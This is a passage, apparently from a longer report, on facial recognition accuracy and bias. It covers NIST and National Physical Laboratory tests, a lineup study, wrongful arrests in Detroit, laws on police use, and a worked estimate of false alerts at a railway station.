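That loss of matches can matter to the people who choose the settings. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces successfully argued against a measure that reduced the technology's bias, because the measure produced fewer potential suspects.

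Cognitec replied that the police were using an old version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says the National Physical Laboratory tested version 5.5 because the national database uses it, while the current version is 5.9. Cognitec says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias. According to a news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has since bought a different algorithm, which it says has "no statistically significant" bias. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes the same laboratory's separate test of an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national matching service.

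A test can also find no statistically significant bias because too few errors occurred to detect it. In the Corsight test, only three volunteers triggered a false alert at a threshold of 55, even with 180,000 photographs enrolled: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. Three people are too few to show whether rates differ between groups. When the testers lowered the threshold to 50, more false alerts occurred and the difference became significant.

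NIST still publishes such comparisons. *FRTE Demographics* describes a test that compares photos of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The test sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, then reports the lowest and highest rates for any group. NIST attributes many false negatives to bad photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or a camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people. Better cameras can reduce those errors. But false positives occur even with excellent photographs, so reducing them usually takes a better algorithm or a stricter threshold.

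*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leading algorithms have changed since 2019, but differences between demographic groups persist in NIST's latest one-to-one results. A buyer should therefore ask for both error rates for each group, measured at the threshold the system will use.

### From a search result to a police lineup

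In the United States, police sometimes put a face from a search into a photo lineup and ask a witness whether it shows the culprit. A wrong match will often look like the culprit, because the software selects faces by similarity.

Argueta and colleagues tested whether searching a larger gallery makes witnesses more likely to pick the wrong person. They recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame and used mugshots of eight Black men as targets. For each target, they took the most similar photograph of a different man from galleries of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images.

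Each participant completed six lineups, each with a different target. To learn a target's face, they studied one photograph, then sorted eight others by whether they showed him. They could not continue until they had sorted all eight correctly, which typically took one to five minutes. After a short break, they saw six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the target.

One photograph in each lineup showed either the target or the wrong man found by the search. The other five, called fillers, showed men who looked moderately similar to the target, and all of that target's lineups used the same five.

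| Sixth face in the lineup | Lineups | Chose that face | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 102 | 54.90% | 14.71% | 30.39% |
| Wrong man from 500 images | 208 | 8.17% | 32.21% | 59.62% |
| Wrong man from 5,000 images | 208 | 8.65% | 34.13% | 57.21% |
| Wrong man from about 24,000 images | 104 | 20.19% | 42.31% | 37.50% |

Participants chose the wrong man from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the wrong man from either of the smaller ones, and both differences were statistically significant. With the two smaller galleries, participants chose the average filler 6% to 7% of the time, only slightly less often than the wrong man from the search. With the largest gallery, they chose the average filler 8.5% of the time and the wrong man 20% of the time.

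The evidence is weaker that a larger gallery also makes witnesses more confident. When participants chose someone, their average confidence out of 10 was 5.8 for the gallery of 500 images, 5.4 for 5,000 and 6.2 for 24,000. Only the difference between the 5,000 and 24,000 galleries was significant, and the averages include people who chose a filler.

The main weakness is the small number of faces. Participants saw lineups from the largest gallery for only six of the eight targets, so the 20.19% depends on six wrong men. One or two unusually close lookalikes could account for much of the increase. Accuracy also hardly changed between 500 and 5,000 images, so the results don't establish how errors grow with gallery size.

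The participants were students who had studied clear photographs, not witnesses who had glimpsed someone during a crime. All the targets were Black men, and the results may differ for other groups. The experiment always used the top-ranked face, while police usually have an examiner choose from a list. Argueta and colleagues expect the same problem when an examiner chooses, since a larger gallery makes all the leading candidates look more like the culprit, but they did not test this.

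### The arrest of Robert Williams

Real searches can cover far more people. Argueta and colleagues describe the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested after a search with an image from a shop's surveillance video. The search covered about 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates. An examiner chose the ninth, an outdated driving licence photograph of Williams. Police put his photograph in a lineup, and a witness wrongly identified him.

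The list was more than twice as long as the lists of 100 that led to more mistakes in Heyer and colleagues' experiments. A high top-243 accuracy would mean only that the culprit, if enrolled, was probably somewhere on the list, along with more than 200 photographs of other people, so it would not have made Williams a strong suspect.

The witness's choice was also weaker evidence than it may have seemed. The software had selected the candidates because they resembled the man in the video, and the examiner had then chosen one. A witness who picks the same face may be responding to the same resemblance. A phone record or a receipt that placed Williams at the shop would have been independent evidence.

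Police could also have ruled out Porcha Woodruff, another person wrongfully arrested in Detroit, using information unrelated to her face. She was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description did not mention a pregnancy. The victim had picked an old photograph of her from a lineup, although a newer one was available. The charges were later dismissed.

### Legal responses

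Under an Indiana law in effect since 2026, police who used face recognition to identify a suspect "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. There is no equivalent federal law, but American Psychological Association guidelines also recommend having evidence against a person before including them in a lineup.

The Indiana law doesn't require a particular accuracy or gallery size. This is partly a strength, because even an excellent search system will sometimes return an innocent lookalike. But the law's effect will depend on how much other evidence courts require. By early 2025, 15 states had some law on police use of face recognition, according to Cuellar and colleagues, and courts had begun to require police to disclose when they had used it.

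In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not met its legal duty to consider whether the system might discriminate. Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition* notes that the supplier, NEC, had refused to disclose details of the system, so the force could not fully assess it. The police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test NEC's software.

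The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) announced new safeguards, including an independent watchdog to oversee police use of the technology.

### When benchmark gains carry over

Improvements on a benchmark should still carry over to real use when the photographs and the task resemble those in the test, and there is some evidence that they do.

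Border control is the clearest case of a benchmark resembling real use, because NIST's border photographs come from real crossings and include some of the poor lighting and awkward poses that an operator would face. Kim and colleagues cite a miss rate of 0.13% in a NIST search of 12.4 million people. They describe it as a visa-to-border test, though the previous section gives that test's gallery as 1.6 million. An agency with similar cameras and portraits could expect a low miss rate too, as long as it uses the same algorithm and a similar threshold.

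Earlier versions of the NEC software used with police cameras falsely matched about 1 in 1,000 people with 2,000 to 4,000 photographs enrolled. The Computer Weekly article reports that the newer version falsely matched 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 enrolled. The false match rate per enrolled photograph therefore fell by a factor of 15 to 30.

False alerts in live use have been even rarer. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct and led to 962 arrests. The ten false alerts amounted to 0.0003% of the faces scanned, or about 1 in 330,000, which implies about 3.3 million scans. At the laboratory's rate of 1 in 6,000, that many scans would have produced about 550 false alerts.

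The live watch lists may have been smaller than 10,000, or the software may have improved. The test also enrolled as many women as men, while police watch lists probably contain mostly men, for whom false matches tend to be less common. So a test can overestimate errors in live use as well as underestimate them.

The police figures still don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. They are also weak evidence that searches using surveillance images of unknown people are accurate, because those searches use different photographs and often no threshold. Such searches are common, with UK police running 252,798 searches of stored images in 2024, and the Williams case came from a search of this kind.

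### Working out how many alerts to expect

Suppose a railway station wants to use a watch list of 10,000 photographs. Its cameras record 50,000 passes a day, and one pass in 10,000 is by someone on the list. Staff have time to deal with five false alerts a day. The station can work out what to ask a supplier as follows:

1. Find the number of passes by people who aren't enrolled. Here it is 49,995 a day.
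2. Divide the acceptable number of false alerts by that number. Five divided by 49,995 gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%.
3. Divide the FPIR by the size of the watch list to find the approximate FAR for single comparisons. The result is 1 in 100 million.
4. Ask for the false negative identification rate (FNIR) at an FPIR of 0.01%, with 10,000 photographs enrolled and video from similar cameras. It should count every pass, including those on which the software detects no face.

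Step 3 shows why a verification score is not enough. Even IJB-C has too few non-mated comparisons to measure a FAR of 1 in 100 million.

The Corsight results come close to what the station needs. The National Physical Laboratory gives an FPIR of 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 photographs enrolled. Scaled down in proportion to 10,000 photographs, that is about 1 in 10,300, or 4.9 false alerts a day. If the software finds enrolled people on 89% of their passes, the number of correct alerts depends on how often they come through the station:

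| Share of passes by enrolled people | Enrolled passes a day | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 44.5 | 4.9 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 48% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 8% |

At the station, about half the alerts would be wrong, so staff should treat an alert as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of identity.

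The estimate of 4.9 false alerts a day is uncertain because it depends on the three volunteers who triggered false alerts in the test. If each of them counts as one independent event, the 95% interval is about one to 14 false alerts a day. The rate the Metropolitan Police reported would give about one a week, but that rate came from different software and watch lists.

False alerts may also fall mainly on one group. If a tenth of the passes are by people from a group whose FPIR is ten times everyone else's, that group would receive 53% of the false alerts. The station should ask for each group's FPIR at the chosen threshold, because the overall rate would not show this.

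A pilot can then test the estimate on the station's own cameras. Six days would include 300,000 passes and about 30 false alerts, which would be enough for the rule of 30 if all the passes were independent. They are not, because many commuters pass every day, so the station should run the pilot for longer. It should fix the threshold beforehand and have staff record whether each alert is correct. To measure misses, it can enrol volunteers and log each of their passes, including some after dark and during the busiest hours.
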